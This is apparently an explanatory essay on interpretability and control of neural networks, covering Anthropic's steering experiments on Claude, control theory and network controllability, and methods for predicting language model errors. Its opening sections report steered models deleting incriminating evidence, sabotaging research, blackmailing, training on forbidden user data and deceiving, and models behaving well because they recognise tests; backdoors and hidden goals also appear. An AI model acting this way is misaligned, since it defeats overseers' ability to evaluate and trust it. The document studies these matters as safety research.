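Developers sometimes want a change they can't reliably get by asking the model for it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the model often said it seemed to be in a test. It might have been behaving well for that reason, and telling it the situation was real would not have ruled this out. Google DeepMind's team points out that it is also very hard to write test scenarios realistic enough to avoid the problem, and considers Anthropic's response a good example of pragmatic research.

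The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, describes an experiment with 14 directions that researchers suspected of supporting awareness of tests. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of short prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in turn, at every word.

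One evaluation used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself before an inspection. Without steering, Claude said it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never took the harmful action. Steering away from any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often, and with some directions it also began to take harmful actions. The highest rate was 8–9%, and most of the others were zero or between 1% and 5%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took harmful actions about 11% of the time without steering.

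Anthropic also tried ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The random features reduced talk of tests less than the chosen ones did, and they never led to a harmful action. This makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect as the chosen features. The comparison is less exact for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those to the same length as the SAE features.

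The effect also depended on the scenario. Harmful actions rose from zero to one or a few cases in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in a set about financial crime. Anthropic concluded that Claude's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but took the unchanged results as a sign that the model was fairly well aligned anyway. Google DeepMind goes further, saying that the original tests had measured awareness of evaluation instead of alignment, but Anthropic's figures support the milder conclusion.

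The two accounts also differ over SAEs. Google DeepMind says the best method was a vector from a single pair of prompts, which SAEs did not beat despite the work that had gone into them. But in separate, longer automated audits, Anthropic found at least two directions that increased several kinds of worrying behaviour, and one was the SAE feature "Fake or suspicious content". With that feature turned down, the model trained a system on user data after noting that the rules forbade it.

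Anthropic did all this without a causal map, which is good evidence that useful control can come from very partial knowledge of a network's internals. But its researchers did use some knowledge of internals, because they chose the directions by what each seemed to represent. Random directions had much less effect, which gives some support to the view that what a direction represents matters.

Anthropic has repeated the test on several models released in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes its finding that steering Opus 4.6 away from awareness of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially misuse and going along with a deployer's harmful instructions, and had little effect on other evaluations. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a modest effect on deception and on leaving out important information, slightly larger than in earlier models. The underlying problem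 remains, as Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 had, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*.

### What success leaves unexplained

Critics of judging methods by results worry most about the cases that nobody tests. Someone who tested difference-of-means steering only on SteerEval's broad requests would have concluded that it was as good as prompting. Google DeepMind sees a similar danger in its own approach. A lie detector that responds only to phrases like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a proxy task and still miss a model that deceives without saying so. The team recommends continuing to check whether a task tracks the real goal, and changing the task if it doesn't. This is harder for deception than for most things because people can't yet label examples of it with confidence, as Smith and colleagues at the same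 company found.

The difficulty is greater with backdoors, which are hidden triggers, such as a rare phrase, that make a model misbehave. A model with a backdoor will pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) asks whether anyone can check for backdoors by testing behaviour alone, and argues that no one can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability. Backdoors are a strong reason to want something beyond behavioural tests, but that doesn't show that current interpretability methods can provide it, and the record on small networks is not encouraging.

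Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without knowing why the intervention worked. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, steering caused Claude to delete incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually comes before such an action. The researchers suggest that Claude may have defaulted to whatever action the scenario made available, or that steering may have damaged its ability to reason. If the damage explains the result, the number of harmful actions is weak evidence of what the model would do if it believed a situation was real. They also consider whether a steering direction might have mixed awareness of tests with something closer to ethical behaviour. They think this is unlikely because of the content of the prompts and of the texts that activated the features, neither of which was about ethics.

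The results for Opus 4.6 can also be read in two ways. The increase in misbehaviour could mean that the model is less safe in ordinary use than in tests. Or, as Anthropic suggests, reasoning about whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse. If so, the same reasoning would occur in ordinary use, and the original results would stand. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know which is true. thezvi thinks it should not be very hard to find out.

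People who favour the pragmatic approach can reply that more experiments on behaviour might settle such questions, as they did for the shutdown case, and they may well be right. But the question here is whether awareness of tests causes the model to refuse misuse in ordinary conversations, and an answer would itself describe part of the model's causal structure. Pragmatists therefore still need some knowledge of that structure, even if they can do without a complete account.

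### Judging understanding by its uses

If researchers value only work that improves a score, they may stop doing work whose use is not yet clear. For this reason, Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the steering experiments on Claude, is wary of relying too much on set tasks. According to Google DeepMind, his team began by wondering what would happen if they steered the model towards the idea that it was in real use, and found that it became more likely to blackmail someone.

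Choosing a direction by its score would have worked badly in that project. Several directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone, so stopping those mentions did not show which direction mattered. If the researchers had instead searched for the direction that produced the most blackmail, they could no longer have used the amount of blackmail as evidence about the original model.

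Google DeepMind's team accepts that Lindsey's group does well by following its curiosity, but attributes this partly to good judgement and early access to new models, which few others have. It recommends that most people explore for a period fixed in advance, then test whether what they learned helps predict or change anything. The team aims for two weeks but says the right length will vary. Lindsey also uses objective tasks at the end of a project, so the disagreement is mainly about how early to introduce them.

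Orgad and colleagues propose a standard for the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide decisions outside interpretability, and they grade it by how precisely it specifies an action and how well someone has tested that action. A vague remark that a finding could help safety research would rank low on both. Their checklist includes beating prompting and fine-tuning, showing that an effect holds across different settings, and checking that other abilities survive. Their examples of actionable work include ReFT and a 2025 robotics project by Agia and colleagues, who estimated which training demonstrations were making a robot perform worse and got state-of-the-art results with only 33% of the original data.

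Orgad and colleagues don't want to apply this standard to every project. They give the example of Geva and colleagues, who in 2021 described certain layers of a language model as a store that returns information associated with patterns in the text. That work recommended no action, but it led others to develop methods for editing facts in a model. If every project had to beat a prompt, it would have been judged a failure, and nobody could have known in 2021 that this judgment was wrong.

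Google DeepMind's best answer to the worry is that a task can test understanding directly. Samuel Marks and colleagues fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal practised finding it. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin tested an explanation of what models learn when developers train them to reason step by step, by comparing such a model with the original. The two mostly made similar predictions but differed at a few points, such as the start of a "Wait" sentence, where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that the original model could already do this but didn't do it at the right points.

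In a test, Venhoff and Arcuschin let the original model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They did not have to trace a circuit to build the combination, but they needed a correct idea of what the training had changed.

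## What control theory proves about wiring and control

Control theory is the branch of mathematics and engineering that studies how to make a changing system, such as a rocket or a power grid, behave as desired. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) defines a system as controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other in finite time. A state is the set of values of all the system's variables.

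Control theorists use "structural" to describe knowledge of the wiring alone, meaning which variables directly affect which others. People who think causal structure is enough to control a network assume more than this, because a causal model also includes the rule for how each variable depends on the others.

### Kalman's rank test

The theory is simplest for linear systems, where each variable changes at a rate that is a weighted sum of the variables and the inputs:

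ẋ = *A*x + *B*u

Here x lists the N variables, ẋ their rates of change and u the inputs. *A* contains the weights of the connections between variables, and *B* shows which variables each input acts on. Rudolf Kalman proved in the 1960s that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*ᴺ⁻¹*B*]

has rank N, which means that its columns point in N independent directions. The columns of *B* are the directions in which the inputs push the system, those of *AB* are the directions in which it moves as a result, and so on. If the system starts at zero, every state it can reach is a weighted sum of these columns. If they all lie in one plane, no input can get the system out of that plane.

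Balancing a stick on one's palm passes the test, at least while the stick is nearly upright. The system has two variables, the position and speed of the top of the stick, and one input, the position of the hand.

### Wiring without weights

Biologists often know that one gene affects another without knowing how strongly. In 1974, C.-T. Lin asked what one can conclude about control when only the connections are known. He called a system structurally controllable if some choice of weights for its existing connections makes it controllable. In such a system, almost every choice of weights works. Weights drawn at random have zero probability of failing, and a tiny change to weights that do fail makes the system controllable.

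A network with three nodes shows how this works. The input acts on node 1, which drives node 2 with weight *a* and node 3 with weight *b*. Node 2 also feeds back on itself with weight *d*, and node 3 does so with weight *c*:

ẋ₁ = u, ẋ₂ = *a*x₁ + *d*x₂, ẋ₃ = *b*x₁ + *c*x₃

The three columns in Kalman's test are (1, 0, 0), (0, *a*, *b*) and (0, *ad*, *bc*). They are independent if the determinant of the matrix they form is not zero, and that determinant is

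*ab*(*c* − *d*).

The wiring therefore permits control, but control fails if *c* equals *d*. In that case the quantity *b*x₂ − *a*x₃ changes at a rate that depends only on itself, so the input can't affect it. Without the self-connections, *c* and *d* are both zero and control fails for all values of *a* and *b*. Liu and Barabási compare this to two subordinates who share one superior and so can't receive separate orders. Lin proved that wiring rules out control in only two situations: when no input can reach some node, and when some group of nodes receives connections from fewer nodes than it contains.

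A system that is controllable for almost all weights can still be impractical to control. For example, if *a* and *b* are 1, *d* is 0 and *c* is 0.001, the system passes Kalman's test. But the gap between nodes 2 and 3 grows at only 0.001 times the value of node 3, so opening a gap of 1 within a second requires pushing node 3 to an average of 1,000.

Yang-Yu Liu, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Albert-László Barabási applied Lin's theory to large real networks in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), counting how many separate inputs each network needs. They select as many connections as possible such that no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. If the network has n nodes and the largest such selection has m connections, it needs n − m inputs, or one if n − m is zero. *Optimality of Fast Matching Algorithms for Random Networks* (2015) states this method as a theorem.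 In the example without self-connections, the selection can include only one of the two arrows from node 1, so the network needs two inputs, compared with one when it has self-connections.

Liu, Slotine and Barabási found that sparse networks with a few highly connected nodes need the most inputs, and that the nodes to control tend not to be the highly connected ones. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2012), in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*, objected that in most if not all real networks a single input is enough, provided it goes to a suitable set of nodes. A node has a self-connection if its value decays by itself, as the amount of a protein in a cell does. If every node has a self-connection, all of these connections can be selected, and the formula gives one input for any network. The number of inputs may therefore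 depend more on whether researchers drew the self-connections than on the rest of the wiring.

Wiring also depends on the choice of variables. When *c* equals *d*, one can replace node 3 with a node for *b*x₂ − *a*x₃. No other node has an arrow to this new node, so the new diagram rules out control for all weights, although the old one permitted it for almost all. Kalman's test gives the same answer for both descriptions because it uses the actual weights. Anyone who applies structural controllability to a neural network's activations must therefore again choose an encoding, even if they consider only linear ones.

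### Predicting which neurons a worm needs

The best experimental evidence that wiring alone can be informative comes from the roundworm *C. elegans*. *Network control principles predict neuron function in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* (Yan, Vértes and colleagues, 2017) uses a map of 279 of the worm's neurons and 95 muscles. In this map, 2,194 one-way synapses and 1,028 two-way electrical junctions connect the neurons. The paper treats the touch-sensing neurons as inputs and the muscles as outputs, and assumes that the system behaves linearly near a resting state.

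Yan and colleagues asked how many muscles the touch neurons could control independently. This is less demanding than controlling every cell, and *Target control of complex networks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) had shown that such goals can require fewer inputs. In an intact worm, the touch neurons could control 89 muscles. Yan and colleagues then deleted each of 103 classes of neurons from the map in turn. No deletion cut the touch neurons off from the muscles, so a search for broken paths would not have predicted any loss of control. But nine deletions reduced the number of muscles the touch neurons could control independently. Biologists already had evidence that eight of these classes were involved in movement. The ninth, a single neuron called PDB, had no known role in it.

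PDB belongs to a part of the network where signals reach seven muscles through five motor neurons, so at most five of those muscles can move independently, and at most four without PDB. To test the prediction, the researchers killed PDB with a laser in 43 worms and compared them with 35 that had a sham procedure. Worms normally make most of their deep turns towards the belly. These turns made up 81.9% of deep turns in the sham group and 63.8% in the worms without PDB.

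A second prediction distinguished between six neurons of one class, DD01 to DD06, which biologists had thought were connected in much the same way. Losing DD04, DD05 or DD06 should reduce muscle control, but losing DD01, DD02 or DD03 should not. Yan and colleagues tested four of them. Worms without DD04 or DD05 moved their tails less as they crawled forward, while those without DD02 or DD03 showed no significant change. The prediction was more specific than the one about PDB, but tossing a coin for each neuron would still get all four right one time in 16.

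Most of the predictions also held when the map contained errors. Those for PDB and the seven classes of motor neurons still held after the researchers randomly changed as many as 100 connections.

Yan and colleagues could predict from the wiring that PDB should matter for movement, but not that the worm would turn away from its belly more often. They also say that the wiring can't distinguish two behaviours with the same input and output cells. They derived their predictions from the response to touch but tested them on worms crawling freely over food. A follow-up, *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, extends the method to the loss of two or three neurons at once, but only in simulation. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, its neural activity and its behaviour as still unresolved.

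### Controlling the loops in a nonlinear system

Some researchers work with nonlinear systems directly and aim for a weaker kind of control. Many such systems end up in one of a few stable patterns of activity, called attractors. Biologists often treat each cell type as an attractor of its gene network. In that model, changing a cell's type requires being able to reach the right attractor, but not every possible state.

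A feedback vertex set is a group of nodes that includes at least one from every loop in the wiring. Atsushi Mochizuki and colleagues proved that holding these nodes at their values in a chosen attractor moves the rest of the network to that attractor. *NETISCE*, which presents a tool for reprogramming cells, gives the main condition, that each node's level must tend to decay. Holding these nodes works because it breaks all the loops. The nodes that depend only on the held ones settle first, then the nodes that depend on those, and so on through the network.

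This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of wiring, since the diagram alone identifies which nodes to hold for a wide range of nonlinear rules. The values at which to hold them must come from measuring the target attractor or solving the equations. Jorge Zañudo, Gang Yang and Réka Albert compare the method with structural controllability in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016). Lin's theory guarantees that an input signal exists but doesn't specify it, while the method based on feedback vertex sets takes the nodes' values from the target attractor but doesn't guarantee that any signal can hold them there.

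The theorem is of little help with a language model. While the model processes a fixed text, activations affect only later layers, so there are no loops to break. A loop appears when the model generates text, because each new word becomes part of its input. The nodes to hold would then be the words themselves, and holding them would mean choosing the model's entire output, which a developer could do without the theorem.

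### The same wiring with different rules

Gates and Rocha (2016), in *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics*, kept the wiring of networks fixed and changed the rules to test how well wiring predicts control. They used Boolean networks, in which every variable is 0 or 1 and a logical rule computes its next value from the variables connected to it. For small networks, they could check every combination of rules and every state.

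In one network that Gates and Rocha studied, variable 1 affects variables 2 and 3, and variable 2 also affects 3. Structural controllability predicts that someone who can change variable 1 at will can bring the network into any state. There are 64 possible sets of rules for this wiring, and the prediction was right for only eight of them. Every connection makes a difference in 20 of those sets, and the prediction was right for four of these.

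Two networks can have the same arrows but differ in which states they can be made to reach. Suppose that in both networks we choose the values of variable 1, and variable 2 copies variable 1's previous value. In the first network, variable 3 becomes 1 if exactly one of the other two was 1, and we can produce any combination of values by choosing the last few values of variable 1. In the second, variable 3 becomes 1 only if both of the others were 1. This network can never reach a state in which variable 2 is 0 and variable 3 is 1, because variable 3 can only be 1 if variable 1 was 1 one step earlier, and in that case variable 2 is 1 as well.

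Gates and Rocha also studied three variables connected in a loop, each with a self-connection, which allows 4,096 sets of rules. Structural controllability predicts that controlling any one variable is enough for full control, but it was not enough for 77% of the sets. Full control means being able to reach every state, which is a strict standard, so they also checked whether controlling one variable was enough to move the network between its attractors. It was not enough for 36% of all sets, or for 65% of those with more than one attractor.

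Models of real biological systems gave similar results. According to structural controllability, one variable should be enough to control a 12-variable model of how yeast cells divide. But changing that variable gave access to only 19% of the attractors on average, and moving freely between all of them took four variables. In a 17-variable model of fruit fly development, three variables were enough to move between all the attractors. Structural controllability identified groups of four, each containing those three and one not needed for this purpose. None of these groups gave full control, and five other groups of four did better.

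These results are strong evidence against relying on wiring alone to control nonlinear systems. They don't refute Lin's theorem, which is about linear systems. They are also only weak evidence against the view that causal structure is enough, because a causal model includes the rule for variable 3, which a diagram of arrows omits. Wiring can still help to narrow a search. *Leveraging network structure in nonlinear control* (Rozum and Albert, 2022) reviews methods that choose which variables to target by combining wiring with other common features of biological models, such as the tendency for an increase in one variable to push another in a consistent direction.

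### What carries over to a trained network

Lin's theory is meant for people who don't know the weights, but a neural network's developer knows all of them and can also set any activation directly. In Kalman's test, *B* then has an independent column for every variable, so the controllability matrix has full rank whatever the connections are. Controllability is an interesting question only when access is limited, such as when a user can only write prompts or a developer wants to make small changes at a single layer.

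A developer also can't assume that trained weights will avoid the exceptional cases in Lin's theorem. The theorem holds for almost all weights, but engineers deliberately made some of the weights in language models equal. In the standard equations, which *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) sets out, each layer adds its results to the activations it received. Every activation therefore has a self-connection with a weight of exactly 1, as in the case where *c* equals *d*. This doesn't show that language models are uncontrollable, because other connections may offset the effect of the equal weights.

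Nonlinearity can also make control possible where the linear theory rules it out. In the three-node network without self-connections, suppose node 3 now grows at a rate equal to the cube of x₁, so that ẋ₂ = x₁ and ẋ₃ = x₁³. If someone holds node 1 at 2 for a sixth of a second, then instantly switches it to −1 for a third of a second, node 2 rises by 1/3 and falls by 1/3, ending where it began. Node 3 rises by 4/3 and falls by 1/3, ending 1 higher. With linear rules, the same wiring would never allow node 3 to change while node 2 ended where it began.

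None of this helps a developer decide which state a network should be in. Kalman's test can show that some input can move the activations to a given point, but not whether the model will give honest answers there. The developer has to learn that by running the model and looking at its answers, or by knowing what the state represents.

### Controllability of language models

Researchers have begun applying control theory to language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work, which covers prompts, edits to a model's weights and changes to its activations.

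Some work on steering language models treats a model's layers as successive moments in time. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* shows that ordinary steering amounts to proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error. It adds two standard terms from control engineering, one for the error accumulated over earlier layers and one for how fast the error is changing. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) approximates each layer with a linear system, which makes it possible to calculate a correction for each layer that balances accuracy against the size of the intervention.

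This works only if the approximation is good enough. To check it, the researchers measured how small changes to the activations entering each layer of Gemma-2-2B affect those leaving it, and found similar effects across related prompts, such as prompts about dogs. They also derived a limit on how far the activations can stray from their intended path, and the activations stayed within it in ten trials. Someone has to choose that path, and the limit doesn't guarantee that it leads to the desired behaviour. The approximation may become more useful as models grow, since *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that small linear systems imitate the local behaviour of larger models increasingly well, although this trend has only been observed, not proved.

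Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, prove results that require no knowledge of a model's internals. They treat a conversation as a control system in which the user's messages are the inputs and some measured property of the reply, such as its formality, is the output. An output is reachable from a given opening message if some sequence of further messages produces it. The model is controllable over a range of outputs if the user can reach every output in that range, whatever the opening message.

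Nobody can try every message, so Cheng and colleagues divide the possible outputs into N categories and sample messages at random. If the number of samples is at least N and at least

log(δ/N) / log(1 − *p*),

then with probability at least 1 − δ the sample will include every category that random messages produce with probability *p* or more. The proof needs only independent samples and a finite number of categories. A category with probability *p* is missed by all *m* samples with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of the N categories is at most N(1 − *p*)ᵐ. With ten categories, and δ and *p* both at 0.05, 104 samples are enough. A second theorem gives the number of opening messages to sample in order to estimate which outputs are reachable from most of them.

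In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three models with three to four billion weights for stories of a given formality, from 0 to 1, and gave them feedback over five turns. Without examples in the prompt, none of the models was fully controllable. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole range from at least 90% of opening messages, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models often overshot, even though the feedback included the requested score and the one they had just produced. Larger versions of Qwen did better without examples, but even the 14-billion-weight version missed the requested score by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores chosen at random. Results varied with the task, and Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request.

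These guarantees hold only for the chosen kinds of messages, opening messages and measurement, as Cheng and colleagues note. The method can't show what inside SmolLM3-3B prevents it from reaching the whole range, and it may count a rare output as unreachable. With only two categories and the same δ, a developer would need about 3.7 million samples to detect an unsafe reply that one random message in a million produces. An attacker who searches for such a message might find it much sooner.

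## Whether a known mechanism predicts behaviour on new inputs

Someone who tests a model on random messages can easily miss a rare failure. If they understood the mechanism behind the model's replies, they might predict the failure without having seen it. The four views differ on how well this should work.

If causal structure is enough, a causal model that holds on familiar inputs should also help predict what the network does on unfamiliar ones, and do so better than activation patterns that merely accompany the behaviour. People who think structure is empty without an encoding would expect this only if researchers limit how they match the causal model to the network, since the theorem on unrestricted alignment maps shows that almost any causal model can be matched without such limits. If control requires knowing what states represent, predictions should get worse when researchers lack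 that knowledge. If developers need to know little about internals, the network's confidence in its answer should predict its behaviour about as well as any mechanism does.

### Predicting when a model is wrong

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, had answered correctly. They used five tasks for which earlier research had proposed a causal model:

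- completing a sentence with the right name, as in Sutter and colleagues' tests, with a variable for whether that name came first or second
- judging whether a price lies between two others, with one variable for each comparison
- naming the country a city is in, with a variable for the country
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, with a variable for the position of the chosen option
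- following an instruction not to reveal anything about the Harry Potter books, with a variable for refusal.

The researchers changed each task in two ways that should not affect the right answer, such as adding typing errors or rewording the question. They chose changes that made the model less accurate.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model computed the relevant variable. Suppose the test sentence says that Juana and Kristi were at the bar and that Kristi gave someone a mango. The answer, Juana, is the first name. Huang and colleagues take another sentence, which they know the model completes correctly. For example, Tom and Ann were at the bar and Tom gave someone a mango, so the answer is Ann, the second name. They then run the model on this sentence with the variable's value from the test sentence. If the model had worked out that the answer to the test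 sentence was the first name, it should now say "Tom". They repeat this with *k* sentences, and the score is

(number of outputs that match the causal model's prediction) / *k*.

Using many sentences helps separate the effect of the variable from that of the rest of the text. A low score suggests that the model did not use its normal mechanism on the test sentence, so Huang and colleagues predict that its answer was wrong.

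Their second method, value probing, needs fewer runs of the model. They train a linear classifier on correctly answered inputs to read the variable's value from the directions that carry it. On a new input, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. If the activations lie close to the boundary between "first" and "second", the score is low.

They compared these methods with the probability the model gave to its own output, and with probes trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. One probe used the activations at the last word of the prompt, a common choice that ignores causal role. Another used activations from the part of the network that carried the causal variable. The table gives the results for one change per task. Each cell shows the score on familiar inputs, then the score after the change. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and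 1 is perfect.

| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at last word | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, different currency symbol | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.69 | 0.89, 0.78 | 0.91, 0.86 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 0.91, 0.81 | 0.80, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Cities, examples only from Suriname | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.90, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.65 | 0.91, 0.93 |
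| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.79, 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.68, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.94, 0.65 | 0.77, 0.65 | 0.92, 0.77 |

On familiar inputs, a probe that ignored causal role was often as good as any other method. When the inputs changed, the probe lost most of its advantage, while counterfactual simulation scored best on eight of the ten changes and beat earlier methods by about 14% on average. But when the Harry Potter passages were longer, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86, lower than the 0.93 for the model's confidence in the words of its answer.

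The city task shows the same pattern more gradually. Huang and colleagues began the prompt with two example cities from one country and varied the country. The model's accuracy was 89% with examples from Vietnam and 72% with examples from Suriname. Its confidence became much worse at predicting whether it was correct, with the score for those predictions falling from 0.90 to 0.69, but counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. This is good evidence that causal knowledge improves prediction beyond what correlations and confidence allow, at least when inputs are unfamiliar.

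### What the predictions depended on

Confidence scores need no labelled answers. Huang and colleagues trained their probes on 2,048 answers (1,024 for Harry Potter), half of them wrong. For counterfactual simulation, they found the variable's directions by using DAS on 10,000 pairs drawn from about a thousand right answers. Not needing wrong answers helps where errors are rare. But Huang and colleagues seem to have used some wrong answers to choose which layer to intervene on, because they describe the best layer as the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

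Someone also had to supply the causal model. For names and prices, it is a correct algorithm for the task, so anyone who has it can find the right answer without looking inside the network. The city task is more informative because its causal model specifies only that some variable represents the country. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model covered the position of the chosen option but nothing about law or algebra. Counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than confidence there on familiar inputs.

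Nobody had to know what the internal variables represented to run the test, which favours the view that causal structure is enough. But people did have to understand the outputs. On prices with a different currency symbol, counterfactual simulation scored 0.86 with rules for finding the "yes" or "no" in a long reply, and only 0.62 with word-by-word comparison. To test whether internal labels matter, researchers could give one group a causal model with labels and another the same model with numbered nodes, then ask both to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

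The results are weaker evidence about encodings, because Huang and colleagues used only linear maps and didn't test whether a variable found with a more flexible map would predict as well. If it predicted much worse, that would support the view that structure is uninformative without the right encoding. They did find that directions with a higher IIA generally predicted errors better, until IIA came close to 1. Some early layers had nearly perfect IIA but predicted errors poorly, perhaps because the model computes the variable there whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. A developer could therefore choose between several places that pass the intervention test by comparing how well they predict errors.

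Counterfactual simulation also checks an answer only after the model has given it, so developers can't use the method to predict which user questions the model will handle badly.

### Removing everything outside a circuit

Huang and colleagues changed one or two variables and let the rest of the network run as usual. Researchers testing a circuit often do the reverse and remove everything outside it, as in the XOR experiments. They call the circuit faithful if it still gives the same answers as the full network. Méloux and colleagues measure a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the network's, so the score applies to a particular set of inputs.

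The score also depends on whether researchers replace the parts they remove with zero, their average values, or their values from another input. Suppose a network adds two units, h₁ and h₂, and outputs "yes" if the sum is more than 5. On familiar inputs, h₁ varies between −3 and 3, while h₂ is always 5. The answer then depends only on whether h₁ is positive, so a researcher might propose h₁ as the circuit. The circuit agrees with the network every time if the researcher replaces h₂ with its average, but always outputs "no" if the researcher replaces h₂ with zero, because the sum then never exceeds 5.

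Despite its perfect score on the familiar inputs, the circuit can fail on a new input where h₂ is 9. The network would output "yes" whatever h₁ was, but the circuit, with h₂ replaced by its average, would still output "no" whenever h₁ was negative. A score averaged over the familiar inputs cannot reveal this failure, but an adversarial test, which searches for inputs on which the circuit and the network disagree, might find it.

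### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

A search can still miss the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) instead assumes the worst about everything its explanation leaves out. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the about 16.8 million possible lists.

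Each network has a single attention layer, which gives every number in the list a weight and passes on information in proportion to these weights. Gross and colleagues found that the networks give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight to the output. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, so a number ten higher than another gets more than 200,000 times as much.

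Each of their proofs consists of a program that computes a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights, and a mathematical argument that the program's bound is correct for every network of this kind. The argument is short, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program needs.

The longest proof runs the network on every list and requires no understanding of the mechanism. Gross and colleagues got a shorter proof by showing that if the network is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on more varied lists built from them. Their shortest proofs make fuller use of the mechanism. The network gives very little weight to numbers far below the largest, so the program can treat them all as doing as much harm as the worst of them, instead of checking each one.

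| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Check lists with up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| The same, with worst cases combined less carefully | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure are correct. Proofs with fewer of them tended to be shorter. The first step towards understanding reduced the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lost less than five percentage points of guaranteed accuracy. The next step made the proof only 16 times shorter and lost 25 points.

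The last two rows differ in how the program combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the network contributes *y*, a whole number from 0 to 63, to the right answer, and another contributes −*y* plus a tiny amount that depends on something else. The two parts almost cancel. But if the program finds the worst case for each part separately, it uses *y* = 0 for the first and *y* = 63 for the second, and gets −63 as the lowest possible total. Someone who knows that the second part depends mostly on *y* can move that dependence into the first part before looking for the worst case. This made the proof much tighter with almost no extra computation.

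A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee these proofs give, but it cannot make the guarantee false. When many explanations fit a network's behaviour, as Méloux and colleagues found, researchers could therefore choose between them by comparing the strength of their guarantees. Gross and colleagues found some support for this. Several of their proofs assume that attention depends only on a number's size, and these tended to give tighter bounds for networks that came closer to meeting that assumption, though the relationship was loose.

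The proofs give a stronger kind of control than error prediction because they cover every possible list. They don't require anyone to know what an internal state represents, although knowing that attention tracks size helped the researchers find them. But the network is tiny, and worst-case errors in an approximate explanation add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices at once and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the estimated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

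*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers on the method and recommends the method for judging any causal account of a network, regardless of how researchers developed the account.

### From proofs to estimates

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens. ARC, which funded their work, has taken this approach. In a later overview of ARC's research, one of its researchers describes a conjecture called the Matching Sampling Principle. The conjecture is that for every architecture, one can estimate a property of a network from its weights at least as well as by trying random inputs, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm that does this for the average output of multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of network, when the inputs follow a bell curve. The algorithm calculates how the distribution of values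 changes from one layer to the next, and is more efficient than sampling.

Trained networks are harder because their weights aren't random. ARC plans to give the estimator "advice" about structure that training has added. The ARC researcher says they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this.

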